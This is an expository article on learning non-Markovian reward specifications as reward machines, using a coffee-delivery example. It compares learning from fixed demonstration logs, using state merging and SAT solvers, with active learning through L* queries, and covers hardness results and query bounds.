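# Learning what is rewarded: active queries compared with fixed demonstration data

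## Reward specifications, traces and three ways of collecting evidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the reward in code beforehand. Reward learning deals with the harder case, in which the agent does not know what earns reward and must work it out. In passive learning, it infers the rule from data it did not choose, such as recordings of an expert at work. In active learning, it chooses which evidence to obtain next based on what is still uncertain, either by asking a person a question or by trying something and seeing whether it earns reward. Either way, the agent acts on a hypothesis about the reward, which may be wrong. The hypothesis may take the form of a logical formula, a small automaton or a neural network that scores behaviour. Any such explicit account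 of what earns reward is called a reward specification.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). The probabilities p are the dynamics of the environment. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

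Many ordinary tasks have rewards that break the Markov assumption, and these rewards are called non-Markovian. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. If the state holds only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. An agent that treats such a reward as Markovian may learn to make coffee always or never, whether or not anyone has asked. Which it learns depends on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making coffee.

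Much of the research uses a simpler version in OfficeWorld, a simulated floor of 12 by 9 squares with a coffee machine and an office on it. In the Coffee task, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe it, the agent earns 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise. The agent's square cannot determine the reward, because walking in with coffee and walking in without it end on the same square. Their task stops at the first delivery. Suppose it goes on, and write c for the event "takes coffee" and o for the event "enters the office". There is now more than one way to continue the rule:

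- **Rule A:** an office visit earns 1 only if the agent has taken fresh coffee since its last visit.
- **Rule B:** every office visit after the first coffee earns 1.

Rule A pays for deliveries. Under rule B the first coffee works more like a pass that never expires.

### Two reward machines

Both rules need only one bit of memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards, so it can supply this memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "simple" version with a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀. Given the current machine state and the events of the latest step, a function δᵤ returns the next machine state and a function δᵣ returns the reward, which is a number. A machine may also have terminal states that end the task, but this task never ends, so its machine has none. A labelling function L connects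 the machine to the environment by mapping each step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that occurred in it. Since L takes the whole step as input, it can distinguish entering the office from standing in it.

Here are the two rules as machines. Each entry gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | Event | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | c | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 |
| u₀ | o | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
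| u₁ | c | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 |
| u₁ | o | **u₀**, 1 | **u₁**, 1 |

On a step with neither event, both machines stay in their current state and output 0. They differ only after a rewarded visit, when A returns to u₀ and B stays in u₁. So u₁ means "has undelivered coffee" in A and "has had coffee at some time" in B.

A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run, with or without the rewards. Both machines output 0, 1 on the trace c, o and 0, 1, 0, 1 on c, o, c, o. The shortest trace on which their outputs differ is c, o, o, where A gives 0, 1, 0 and B gives 0, 1, 1. Their outputs differ on exactly those traces in which the agent, after its first coffee, enters the office twice with no coffee in between.

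Let the agent's state be the pair (s, u), where s is its square and u is the machine state. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 for any other u′. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Neither formula depends on anything before the current pair, so the result is an ordinary MDP, the product of environment and machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task with its machine. In OfficeWorld, the product increases the number of states only from 108 squares to 216 pairs. Under rule A, entering the office from the square next to it gives a reward of 1 if u = u₁ and 0 if u = u₀, and a good policy can enter when u = u₁ and go to fetch coffee when u = u₀.

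The product also lets an agent learn more from each step. Suppose it enters the office without coffee. It earns no reward, but the machine determines what the same step would have earned from u₁, so the agent can still use the step to learn the way to the office for when it does have coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues build a learning method on this, in which the agent learns from one such imagined experience per machine state after every real action.

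All of this works only if the agent tracks the right machine. Suppose it tracks rule A's machine while rule B is the true rule. Before any coffee has been delivered, the agent is in u₀ and the reward at the office is 0. After one delivery, it is in u₀ again, but the reward at the office is 1. The same pair (s, u) now yields two different rewards, which is the original problem.

A reward machine is a finite automaton, so it cannot represent every reward. A Markovian reward needs only one machine state, and "three coffees, then the office" needs a handful. But no reward machine can represent a rule that rewards an office visit whenever the coffees so far outnumber the office visits so far, because that requires counting without bound. Reward machines also depend on the labelling function, which detects events. Parac and colleagues point out that most methods for learning these machines assume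 a perfect detector, and that a learner with a faulty one will learn the wrong machine.

### What a record can contain

A learner after the rule may get three quite different things to work with.

The most informative kind of trace shows the reward at each step, such as c, o, o with rewards 0, 1, 0. This trace alone excludes rule B. Some methods use coarser labels. Parac and colleagues sort traces into those that reached the goal, those that ended in irrecoverable failure and those that are incomplete. They count a machine as valid for a trace if the machine ends in the matching kind of state.

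A demonstration is a trace that an expert produced while pursuing the unknown reward, usually with no rewards shown. The learner has to infer what the expert was pursuing from what it did. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner sees only the states visited and how the expert acts in them, without rewards, machine states or event labels. If the expert acts differently on the same square after two different histories, for example turning towards the office after one and towards the coffee machine after the other, the reward machine must be in different states after those histories. But several reward machines can make the same behaviour optimal, so the learner can at best recover one that would produce the expert's behaviour.

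The third kind of evidence is a comparison, in which a person looks at two traces and picks the better one. The learner sees only which trace was picked, not reward values or expert demonstrations. Under rule A, the traces c, o, o and c, o both total 1, so the person has no reason to prefer either. Under rule B, they total 2 and 1, so the person should usually pick the longer one. Reward models, the learned scoring functions used to shape the behaviour of language models, are trained on comparisons like these.

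### Three regimes

Apart from what the evidence contains, there is the matter of who decides what gets recorded. Three arrangements cover most of the literature.

With *a fixed data set*, the learner uses data that somebody collected earlier. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives an example for comparisons, in which a language model generates responses, people rank them, and the reward model fitted to that log has no influence on its contents. If an office robot's log contains no double visit on a single coffee, rules A and B fit the log equally well.

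Some methods use *fresh data not chosen as a test*. The agent acts mostly to earn reward and learns from whatever turns up. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues start with 200,000 steps of random behaviour, search for a reward machine that fits the resulting traces, and let the agent act on it. When an event occurs that the machine had not allowed for at that point, they add the trace and search again. An unforeseen reward alone does not trigger a new search. Parac and colleagues relearn the machine when the agent produces a trace that doesn't fit it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) do something similar for noisy rewards, using the agent's own explorations.

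With *queries*, the agent chooses evidence based on which questions it would settle. The classic method is L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether the automaton accepts particular traces and whether the hypothesized automaton is correct. The office robot needs to ask only one question: what reward does the trace c, o, o earn?

The middle arrangement is easy to confuse with the last because the agent collects data in the environment in both. The coffee example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is B and the truth is A. After getting coffee, the agent goes in and out of the office expecting 1 each time, but gets 0 on the second visit, so it finds a counterexample almost immediately. Suppose instead that the hypothesis is A and the truth is B. The agent fetches fresh coffee after every delivery because it expects no reward for a second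 visit without it. It earns the 1 per visit that it predicted. It will never deliberately produce the trace c, o, o, so it can keep fetching unnecessary coffee indefinitely.

Such an agent will discover the truth only by accident, if at all. Many methods make the agent take a random action some of the time, say one step in ten. With four directions to choose from, an agent that has just left the office then steps straight back in with a probability of at least 1 in 40, so it should discover the truth within about 40 deliveries. If the revealing trace needed three such wrong turns in a row, the probability would be 1 in 64,000.

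Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found much the same asymmetry in a larger setting. Their agents learn a model of the environment, including its rewards, and train their policies inside it. An agent that also acts tends to go where its model predicts high reward, so it collects data where the model may be too optimistic. They call this self-correction. Across 31 tasks, agents trained on another agent's stored data, with no chance to act, generally did worse. In a simple maze, only the agent that had gathered the data itself reached the goal. Acting on a hypothesis evidently helps a good deal even when nobody designs the actions as tests, but this mechanism catches excessive optimism, so it gives little help to the robot that undervalues the second visit.

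Kang, by contrast, studies a "greedy online" method that makes no attempt to pick informative comparisons. Each round takes responses from the current policy, collects a preference and refits the reward model. Kang proves that the total loss from choosing the reward model's top-ranked response stays bounded however long this continues. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the best response always beats the rest by some minimum margin. It also relies on a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original language model. This penalty guarantees that no response becomes rarer than e^(−2ηB) times its original frequency, where B bounds the rewards and η sets how strongly they influence the policy. Every alternative therefore continues to appear, as with the robot's random steps. The guaranteed frequency can be very low, however. When ηB = 5, it is about 1/22,000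 of the original.

### Active, online and on-policy

Writers in this literature often conflate three distinctions that can vary separately. Learning is active if the learner's uncertainty about the reward determines what evidence comes next, and passive otherwise. It is online if new data arrive during learning, and offline if they don't. It is on-policy if the data come from the policy the agent is currently evaluating or improving, and off-policy otherwise. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the policy being evaluated or improved the target policy, and the policy that generates the data the behaviour policy.

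Learning can be online and passive, as with every agent in the middle regime above, or active and offline. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards and lets the learner request reward labels for a limited number of states. The learner chooses the labels that should yield the best policy, which isn't quite the same as choosing those that would determine the reward. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the learner actively picks comparisons to train a reward model, and a separate offline stage then learns a policy from recorded data. On 12 standard tasks, the reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

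Online learning is often off-policy. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of experience from all their past policies, and keep learning from it while they collect more. The office robot that learns the way to the office from a visit without coffee is also off-policy. Offline learning is nearly always off-policy, because any improvement makes the new policy differ from the one that produced the log. An exception is estimating how well the logging policy itself performs, which is offline and on-policy.

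Whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy is also independent of whether it makes queries. Gaon and Brafman combine the same off-policy learner, Q-learning, with two ways of finding the automaton. One passively fits the traces the agent has stored, and the other uses L*, which makes queries. Their convergence proof for the L* version requires only that the underlying learner converge to an optimal policy and keep trying every action in every state, so an on-policy learner that met those conditions would also work. Parac and colleagues' agent learns on-policy without queries, using PPO.

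Researchers use "active", "on-policy", "off-policy" and "batch" inconsistently. The agent that Chen and colleagues label "Active" gathers its own data but poses no queries. It learns off-policy, as do the two agents they train on its records. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses "on-policy" for data an agent collects round by round and "off-policy" for a static log, which is the online/offline distinction. "Batch" learning can mean learning from a fixed data set, or learning in rounds with new data between them.

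## What a fixed set of traces can and cannot settle

Passive learning is easiest when the traces include rewards. The learner then needs a reward machine that outputs the recorded rewards when given the recorded events. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as finding such a machine with as few states as possible. A large enough machine can always fit the log by storing all of it, so the hard part is predicting the rewards of unrecorded traces.

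Suppose the office robot's log contains these four traces:

| Trace | Rewards |
|---|---|
| c, o | 0, 1 |
| c, c, o | 0, 0, 1 |
| o, c, o | 0, 0, 1 |
| c, o, c, o | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Rule A (a visit earns 1 only with fresh coffee) and rule B (every visit after the first coffee earns 1) both produce these rewards.

### Merging states

One family of methods starts from a prefix tree acceptor, a tree that stores the log. The root stands for the start of a run, each edge stands for an event, and traces share a path until they diverge. For reward traces, each edge also carries the recorded reward. The four traces give ten nodes, which can be named by the events leading to them: the root, c, o, cc, co, oc, cco, coc, oco and coco. The tree is already a machine that fits the log, but it makes no predictions for sequences outside the log.

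The algorithm then shrinks the tree by merging nodes, which means treating them as the same machine state. If both nodes have an edge for the same event, the rewards on those edges must be equal, and the nodes they lead to must also merge, and so on down the tree. A single mismatch rules out the merge. Merging also makes the machine generalise. For example, once node o merges with the root, the event o leads from the root back to itself, so the machine covers the trace o, o, o, which is not in the log.

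Usually many merges are possible, and the algorithm has to choose one. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Rodney Price devised for a competition in learning automata, picks the merge that passes the most tests. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) scores a merge by the number of labels that match when the merge forces them to be compared. Here the labels are rewards. In a common version of the algorithm, the root is the first confirmed state, and the candidates are the nodes one step away from a confirmed state. A candidate that cannot merge with any confirmed state becomes a confirmed state itself. When there is no such candidate, the algorithm performs the highest-scoring merge and checks the candidates again.

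In the example, node c cannot merge with the root, because going to the office earns 1 from c and 0 from the root. So c becomes a second state. The root now plays the part of u₀ and c that of u₁, which leaves three candidates:

| Candidate | Score for merging with the root (u₀) | Score for merging with c (u₁) |
|---|---|---|
| cc | conflict | 1 |
| o | 2 | 2 |
| co | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows the choice between the two rules. Merging co with the root returns the machine to u₀ after a delivery, which is rule A. Merging co with c keeps the machine in u₁, which is rule B. The two merges have equal scores, so the rule the program outputs depends on how it breaks ties.

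### How one wrong merge spoils the rest

Suppose rule A is true and the third trace had one more step, making it o, c, o, o with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0. The robot went back into the office without fresh coffee and earned nothing, so the log now excludes rule B. But the extra step is on the branch that begins with o, and the tests for merging co use the branch that begins with c, so all the scores in the table stay the same.

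If the program breaks the tie by merging co with c, the machine stays in u₁ after a delivery. This rules out the correct merge of o with the root, because that merge would now imply a reward of 1 for the last step of o, c, o, o, where the log has 0. EDSM therefore merges o with c, which is also wrong. Node cc then conflicts with both existing states and becomes a third. The finished machine reproduces all four traces, but it outputs 1 for the second visit in c, o, o, and even for the second visit in o, o, where there is no coffee. If the program had merged o with the root first, the last step of o, c, o, o would have ended up below node co and blocked the merge of co with c.

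Gaon and Brafman warn that a wrong merge does more damage the earlier it happens. Lang and colleagues roughly calculate how much evidence is enough. If an algorithm makes m merges, each of which has passed t independent tests, and each test exposes a wrong merge with probability p, all the merges are right with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^m. An automaton with 64 states and two possible events takes at most 65 merges. With p = ½ and ten tests per merge, the chance that all 65 are right is a little over 93%. With two tests per merge, as in the coffee example, it is less than one in a hundred million.

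The competition results are consistent with this. A hidden random automaton labelled random strings, and entrants had to predict the labels of new strings with 99% accuracy. On automata of about 64 states, EDSM had a median error of 0.4% with 2,499 training strings, but about 48% with 1,521, which is hardly better than guessing. The order of its steps also matters. The version described above confirms every unmergeable candidate before it merges anything, so it has many merges to choose from. In a test with 2,500 strings, reversing that priority raised the median error from 0.4% to 39%.

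### Searching for the smallest machine

EDSM never undoes a merge, whereas a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, can reconsider any choice. Heule and Verwer's *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata* turns the problem into colouring the prefix tree, with one colour for each state of the machine. Nodes that conflict must have different colours, and if two nodes share a colour, their children under the same event must also share one. The formula can be satisfied exactly when k colours are enough. If the solver proves that they aren't, the program adds a colour and tries again. The first k that works gives a smallest machine, and the failure at k − 1 proves that nothing smaller fits.

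Heule and Verwer tested this method on 810 problems with up to 21 states, and it solved each within about five minutes on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. It was slower on average than a search built on EDSM, but faster on the hardest problems. Xu and colleagues use the same idea for reward machines. They require a smallest machine because their proof that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy depends on it. They acknowledge that the method does not scale to large problems.

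The original four traces need two colours, because a visit earns 0 from the root and 1 from c. The root gets colour 1, and c, cc, oc and coc get colour 2, since a visit from any of those four earns 1. Nodes o and co can take either colour, so four two-state machines fit the traces. In two of them, a visit without coffee counts as picking up coffee. Adding the trace o, o with rewards 0, 0 excludes those two. Rules A and B remain, and both have two states, so preferring the smaller machine doesn't distinguish them.

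Only a double visit on a single coffee, as in c, o, o, would show which rule holds, and a demonstrator who knows that rule A holds has no reason to make one. Under rule B, the log would contain many such visits. Their absence therefore suggests rule A, but only to a learner that assumes something about how the demonstrator chooses, as methods for demonstrations without visible rewards do. A learner that only checks whether machines fit the recorded rewards cannot use this evidence.

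A preference for small machines can also do harm. If the log contains only flawless deliveries (c, o, c, o and so on), the smallest machine that fits it has a single state and outputs 1 for every office visit, whether or not the agent got coffee first. An agent that acts on this machine would go straight to the office and earn nothing under either rule.

### Two hardness results

More computing power would not help with rules A and B, because the log doesn't contain the answer. Even when a log contains enough information, finding the right machine can be hard. Two theorems make this precise in different ways.

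E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that, given a finite set of data and a number k, deciding whether the smallest machine that fits the data has at most k states is NP-complete. A proposed machine is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size) would give one for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, which has not been proved, no such algorithm exists.

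Gold's result is about Mealy machines, which produce an output on each transition, as reward machines do, though people often cite it for automata that accept or reject strings. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point this out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*. They also found errors in two later adaptations to accepting automata with two input letters and supplied a correct proof. Gold's result did not cover reward traces, because his data give only the last output for each input string, while a reward trace shows all of them. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, show that the problem remains NP-complete for Mealy machines when the data are one long run with every output visible, even if there are only two possible events and two possible outputs.

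A simpler proof that Dumitru and colleagues build on shows where the difficulty comes from. It takes any network of points joined by lines and assigns each point and each line its own event. If a line joins two points, its event must produce a different label after one point's event than after the other's, so the two points' events must leave the automaton in different states. Finding a small automaton then amounts to colouring the points with few colours so that no two connected points match, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm given logs of several runs can even guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest. Whether this also holds for a single run is still an open question.

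The theorem from 1989 is about prediction, whatever form the hypothesis takes. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, consider a learner that receives random labelled strings and must then predict the labels of new strings from the same source. Suppose a polynomial-time learner could do slightly better than guessing for every automaton of polynomial size and every distribution of strings. Then there would be efficient randomised algorithms for three problems:

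- inverting the RSA encryption function;
- recognising quadratic residues, which means telling whether a number is a square modulo N without knowing the factors of N;
- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

So if even one of these problems is intractable, no such learner exists. A neural network would do no better than an automaton.

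In the proof, the learner is in the position of an eavesdropper. Anyone with a public key can encrypt random messages, and so produce any number of encrypted messages, each labelled with one bit of the original. A small automaton with the secret key built in could assign the same labels. A learner that predicted the labels would be decrypting without the key. The automata in the theorem accept only strings of one fixed length, so in the corresponding reward traces every reward before the last step is 0, and seeing these intermediate rewards doesn't help the learner.

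Neither assumption had been disproved by late 2026. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracks such claims, found on November 28 only rumours that somebody had proved P = NP or broken RSA, with no published proof or factoring method. There has been progress on factoring particular numbers. In September, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes this to faster engineering and estimates that a standard 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor. The theorem depends on how computing time grows with the length of the number, so only a polynomial-time method would undermine it. Shor's algorithm is such a method for quantum computers and would make all three problems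 easy, so the assumption has to be about ordinary computers. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored on quantum hardware with Shor's algorithm is 21.

These two worst-case results don't imply that a typical reward machine is hard to learn. EDSM did well on random automata when it had enough strings. Lang and colleagues also cite a proof by Freund and others that automata with arbitrary transitions but random labels are approximately learnable from random strings if the learner sees the label of every state it passes through. Reward traces do show the reward at every step, but rewards in real tasks are seldom spread at random. Kearns and Valiant note that the worst-case difficulty disappears if the learner can also ask for the labels of strings it chooses, because Dana Angluin's L* then learns any such automaton in polynomial time.

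### Data sets that do suffice

Passive learning provably succeeds when the log contains a characteristic sample, which is a data set from which a given algorithm recovers the true machine, even if the log also contains more correct data. For state merging, the sample must distinguish the states from one another and show where every transition leads.

For the coffee rules, one office visit is enough to tell the two states apart, since it earns 0 from u₀ and 1 from u₁. So for each state and each possible event, the sample needs a trace that reaches the state, takes the event and then visits the office. Three traces are enough. Under rule A they are o, o with rewards 0, 0; c, c, o with 0, 0, 1; and c, o, o with 0, 1, 0. Every wrong merge now causes a conflict immediately, so the order of merging makes no difference. These traces have eight events in total, compared with twelve in the original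 log, which leaves the question open.

Demonstrations seldom contain what the learner needs, because experts avoid wasted steps and the sample includes traces that have them. Under rule A, the robot wastes a step when it visits the office twice without coffee (o, o), takes coffee that it already has (c, c, o), or returns to the office with nothing to deliver (c, o, o). The same holds for most tasks, because the sample must test every event in every state, including the pointless and harmful ones.

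More data from the same source may not help either. Soubki and Heinz (2023) found that state-merging algorithms did worse on a large benchmark than theory suggests they should, and they draw attention to the length of its shortest training strings. Short traces are an important part of a characteristic sample because they test the transitions near the root, where the first merges happen.

Recording every possible trace up to some length avoids the need to design a sample. Lang and colleagues cite a 1973 proof that a simple merging algorithm then finds the smallest machine. For the coffee rules, the eight traces of length three would be enough. But with two possible events, the number of traces doubles with each extra step, and a log of ordinary behaviour will not include them all.

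A learner can't tell from the log alone that its sample is characteristic, because that depends on the unknown machine. The three traces above identify rule A only if the true machine has no more than two states. They fit equally well with a rule that stops giving reward after the tenth delivery.

### When a fixed log is the better choice

Fixed data still have advantages, most obviously that nobody has to take a risk to obtain them. In the office task from *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021), stepping on a decoration makes the agent fail. An agent that tests this for itself has to fail at least once. If the log already contains such a failure, the learner can use it without causing another. When a failure could damage a real machine or harm a patient, this alone may justify passive learning.

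Learning from a fixed set of traces doesn't require anyone to be available to answer questions. *Database-assisted state machine learning* (Walinga, 2024) explains that, for software, active learning requires a running system to query, while passive learning needs only the system's logs, but those logs must already contain all the information the learner needs.

A log is also easy to reuse and check. EDSM and a SAT solver can work on the same traces, and anyone who doubts a state in the resulting machine can look up the traces that forced it to be separate. Data from queries can be harder to reuse, because one learner's questions depend on its own earlier guesses and may be of little use to another. The learned machines can be inspected too. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes the state-merging tool that Gaon and Brafman use, emphasises that its models are interpretable, and uses them to find abnormal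 behaviour in a file system's logs.

An approximate reward machine is often good enough, depending largely on where its errors are. Velasquez and colleagues argue that accepting one reduces the very large amount of data that an exact machine can require. The usual measure of accuracy, used in both the competition and Kearns and Valiant's theorem, tests a machine on new strings from the same source as the training data. By that measure, the one-state machine learned from flawless deliveries is perfect, because it predicts every reward in further flawless deliveries. It fails only when an agent acts on it and stops fetching coffee. Approximate machines are therefore safer for monitoring or explaining the behaviour in the log than for training an agent that will behave differently.

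A learner can also query a fixed log. Walinga stores the traces in a database and lets an algorithm adapted from active learning request the ones it needs, so a huge log never has to fit in memory. The algorithm must handle queries that the database cannot answer. With the four coffee traces, for example, a request for c, o, o would return nothing.

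## Learning a reward machine by asking an ideal teacher

A learner working from a log can't look up whether an unrecorded trace is rewarded. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) instead assumes a teacher who knows the rule and always answers two kinds of question correctly. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace is rewarded. In an equivalence query, the learner presents its whole hypothesis and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a trace for which the hypothesis predicts the wrong reward. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls a teacher who can answer both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher".

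The original L* learns an acceptor, an automaton that reads a trace and ends in either an accepting or a non-accepting state. To express rule A (a visit earns 1 only with fresh coffee) as an acceptor, we count a trace as rewarded if its last event earns 1. We leave out steps on which neither event occurs, and write the trace c, o, o as coo. The last event then earns 1 exactly when it is an office visit straight after a coffee, so rule A becomes the set of traces that end in co.

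### The observation table

L*, as described in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), stores the teacher's answers in an observation table. Each row represents a trace, and each column represents a suffix, a sequence of events added to the end of a trace. The entry in row s and column e is 1 if s followed by e is rewarded, and 0 otherwise.

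Some rows belong to prefixes, the traces that L* uses to represent states. The others belong to extensions, which are prefixes followed by one more event. If two traces have different rows, they must lead to different states, because some suffix earns a reward after one but not the other. If their rows are equal, L* treats them as leading to the same state until an answer from the teacher gives them different rows.

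The table has to pass two checks before it yields a hypothesis:

- It is **closed** if the row of every extension equals the row of some prefix. Otherwise some event would lead to a state that the table doesn't have, and L* turns the offending extension into a prefix.
- It is **consistent** if any two prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same event follows both. Otherwise one state would need two different transitions for the same event. If the rows differ after event a in column e, L* adds the suffix ae as a new column, which separates the two prefixes.

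The hypothesis has one state for each distinct prefix row, and the row of the empty trace is the start state. From the state of prefix s, event a leads to the state with the same row as sa. A state accepts if its entry for the empty suffix is 1. When the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its beginnings to the prefixes, fills in the new entries with membership queries and repeats the checks.

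### A full run on rule A

L* starts with the empty trace as its only prefix and the empty suffix as its only column. It queries the empty trace, c and o. None is rewarded, so each of the three rows contains a single 0 and the table passes both checks. The table has only one distinct row, so the first hypothesis is a one-state acceptor that never accepts, meaning that no trace is rewarded.

L* presents this hypothesis in its first equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample co. L* adds c and co to the prefixes and queries the new extensions cc, coc and coo. The table now contains only the first column of answers below.

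| Row | Kind | Nothing added | Followed by o |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | prefix | 0 | 0 |
| c | prefix | 0 | 1 |
| co | prefix | 1 | 0 |
| o | extension | 0 | 0 |
| cc | extension | 0 | 1 |
| coc | extension | 0 | 1 |
| coo | extension | 0 | 0 |

With one column, the table is closed but inconsistent. The empty trace and c both have the row 0, but adding an office visit to each gives o and co, whose entries are 0 and 1. L* therefore adds the suffix o as a second column. Three of the seven new entries are already known, and the other four need questions about oo, cco, coco and cooo.

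The prefixes now have three distinct rows, and every extension matches one of them, so L* can build this acceptor:

| State | After c | After o | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | c | (empty) | no |
| c | c | co | no |
| co | c | (empty) | yes |

The second hypothesis accepts exactly the traces that end in co, and the teacher answers its equivalence query with yes. The run has used eleven distinct traces and two equivalence queries. L* needs only ten membership queries because the teacher revealed the label of co by returning it as a counterexample.

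One of the eleven traces is coo, the double visit that was missing from the robot's log. L* queries it because it tries every event after every prefix, including events that would make no sense for a robot to choose. If rule B had been true, L* would have queried the same eleven traces, and only the answers for coo and cooo would have been different. The eleven also include oo, cco and coo, which make up a characteristic sample for rule A, so L* has in effect built such a sample without being given the rule.

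If the learner can see the reward at every step, it can use a single run to answer the questions about all of that run's prefixes. The four runs oo, cco, coco and cooo then cover all eleven traces in 13 events, one more than in the original log.

### Why the acceptor needs a third state

Rule A's reward machine has two states, but the acceptor has three. An acceptor is a Moore machine, so its outputs are attached to states, whereas a reward machine's are attached to transitions. The reward machine is in u₀ both at the start and just after a delivery, because future events earn the same rewards in both situations. The acceptor needs a different state for each, since the empty trace is unrewarded and the trace co is rewarded. In the table, the rows for these two traces differ only in the column for the empty suffix. In general, the acceptor may need a separate state for each combination of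 a reward machine state and the reward just received.

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) converts reward machines differently. Its acceptor reads event-reward pairs and accepts a sequence if the machine would have produced those rewards. The acceptor needs one more state than the machine, a dead end for sequences that contain a wrong reward. Rule A again gets three states, but the third serves a different purpose here.

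L* can also learn the reward machine directly. Each table entry is then the reward for the last event, and the first columns are the single events c and o. The empty trace has the row 0, 0 and the extension c has the row 0, 1, so the table isn't closed and L* makes c a prefix. The new extension cc has the same row as c, and co has the same row as the empty trace. L* learns rule A's two-state machine after one equivalence query and questions about ten traces.

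The state-merging algorithm EDSM had to break a tie over node co, whereas L* queries the teacher about coo. Node co has the same row as the empty trace if the last visit earns 0, and the same row as c if it earns 1.

### How many questions L* needs

Suppose the smallest acceptor for the rule has n states. Two traces that lead to the same state of that acceptor get the same answer for every suffix, so their rows are equal and the table has at most n distinct rows. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, because the next hypothesis must classify it correctly while keeping all the earlier distinctions. L* starts with one row, so it receives at most n − 1 counterexamples and makes at most n equivalence queries.

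The number of membership queries is at most the size of the final table. Each counterexample adds at most m prefixes, and repairs for closedness add at most n − 1 more, so there are at most n + m(n − 1) prefixes. Each also has k extensions, and there are at most n columns. That gives at most

(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n

membership queries. For rule A, with k = 2, n = 3 and m = 2, the limit is 63, and the run used eleven traces.

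The bound includes the counterexample length m because the teacher may return a counterexample of any length. If the teacher had answered "never rewarded" with occo instead of co, L* would have needed 17 distinct traces to reach the same acceptor. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar bound for learning reward machines, also proportional to m.

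The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a later version of L* that makes better use of long counterexamples. The learner replaces the first part of the counterexample with the prefix for the state that the hypothesis reaches there, and asks about the resulting trace. Replacing nothing gives the true label and replacing the whole trace gives the hypothesis's wrong label, so at some point replacing one more event changes the answer. Binary search finds this point in about log₂ m questions. For occo, the learner asks about co (rewarded) and then o (unrewarded). The suffix o therefore separates c from the empty trace, and the learner adds only the prefix c and the suffix o. Apart from the counterexample itself, it then needs only the same eleven traces as before.

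This version needs at most (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m membership queries, which is 30 for rule A. For an acceptor with 64 states, two events and counterexamples of up to 16 events, the limit is 12,544. EDSM did well on random automata of about that size with roughly 2,500 strings, so asking questions doesn't necessarily take less data. But L*'s limit applies to every such acceptor, and its result is exact.

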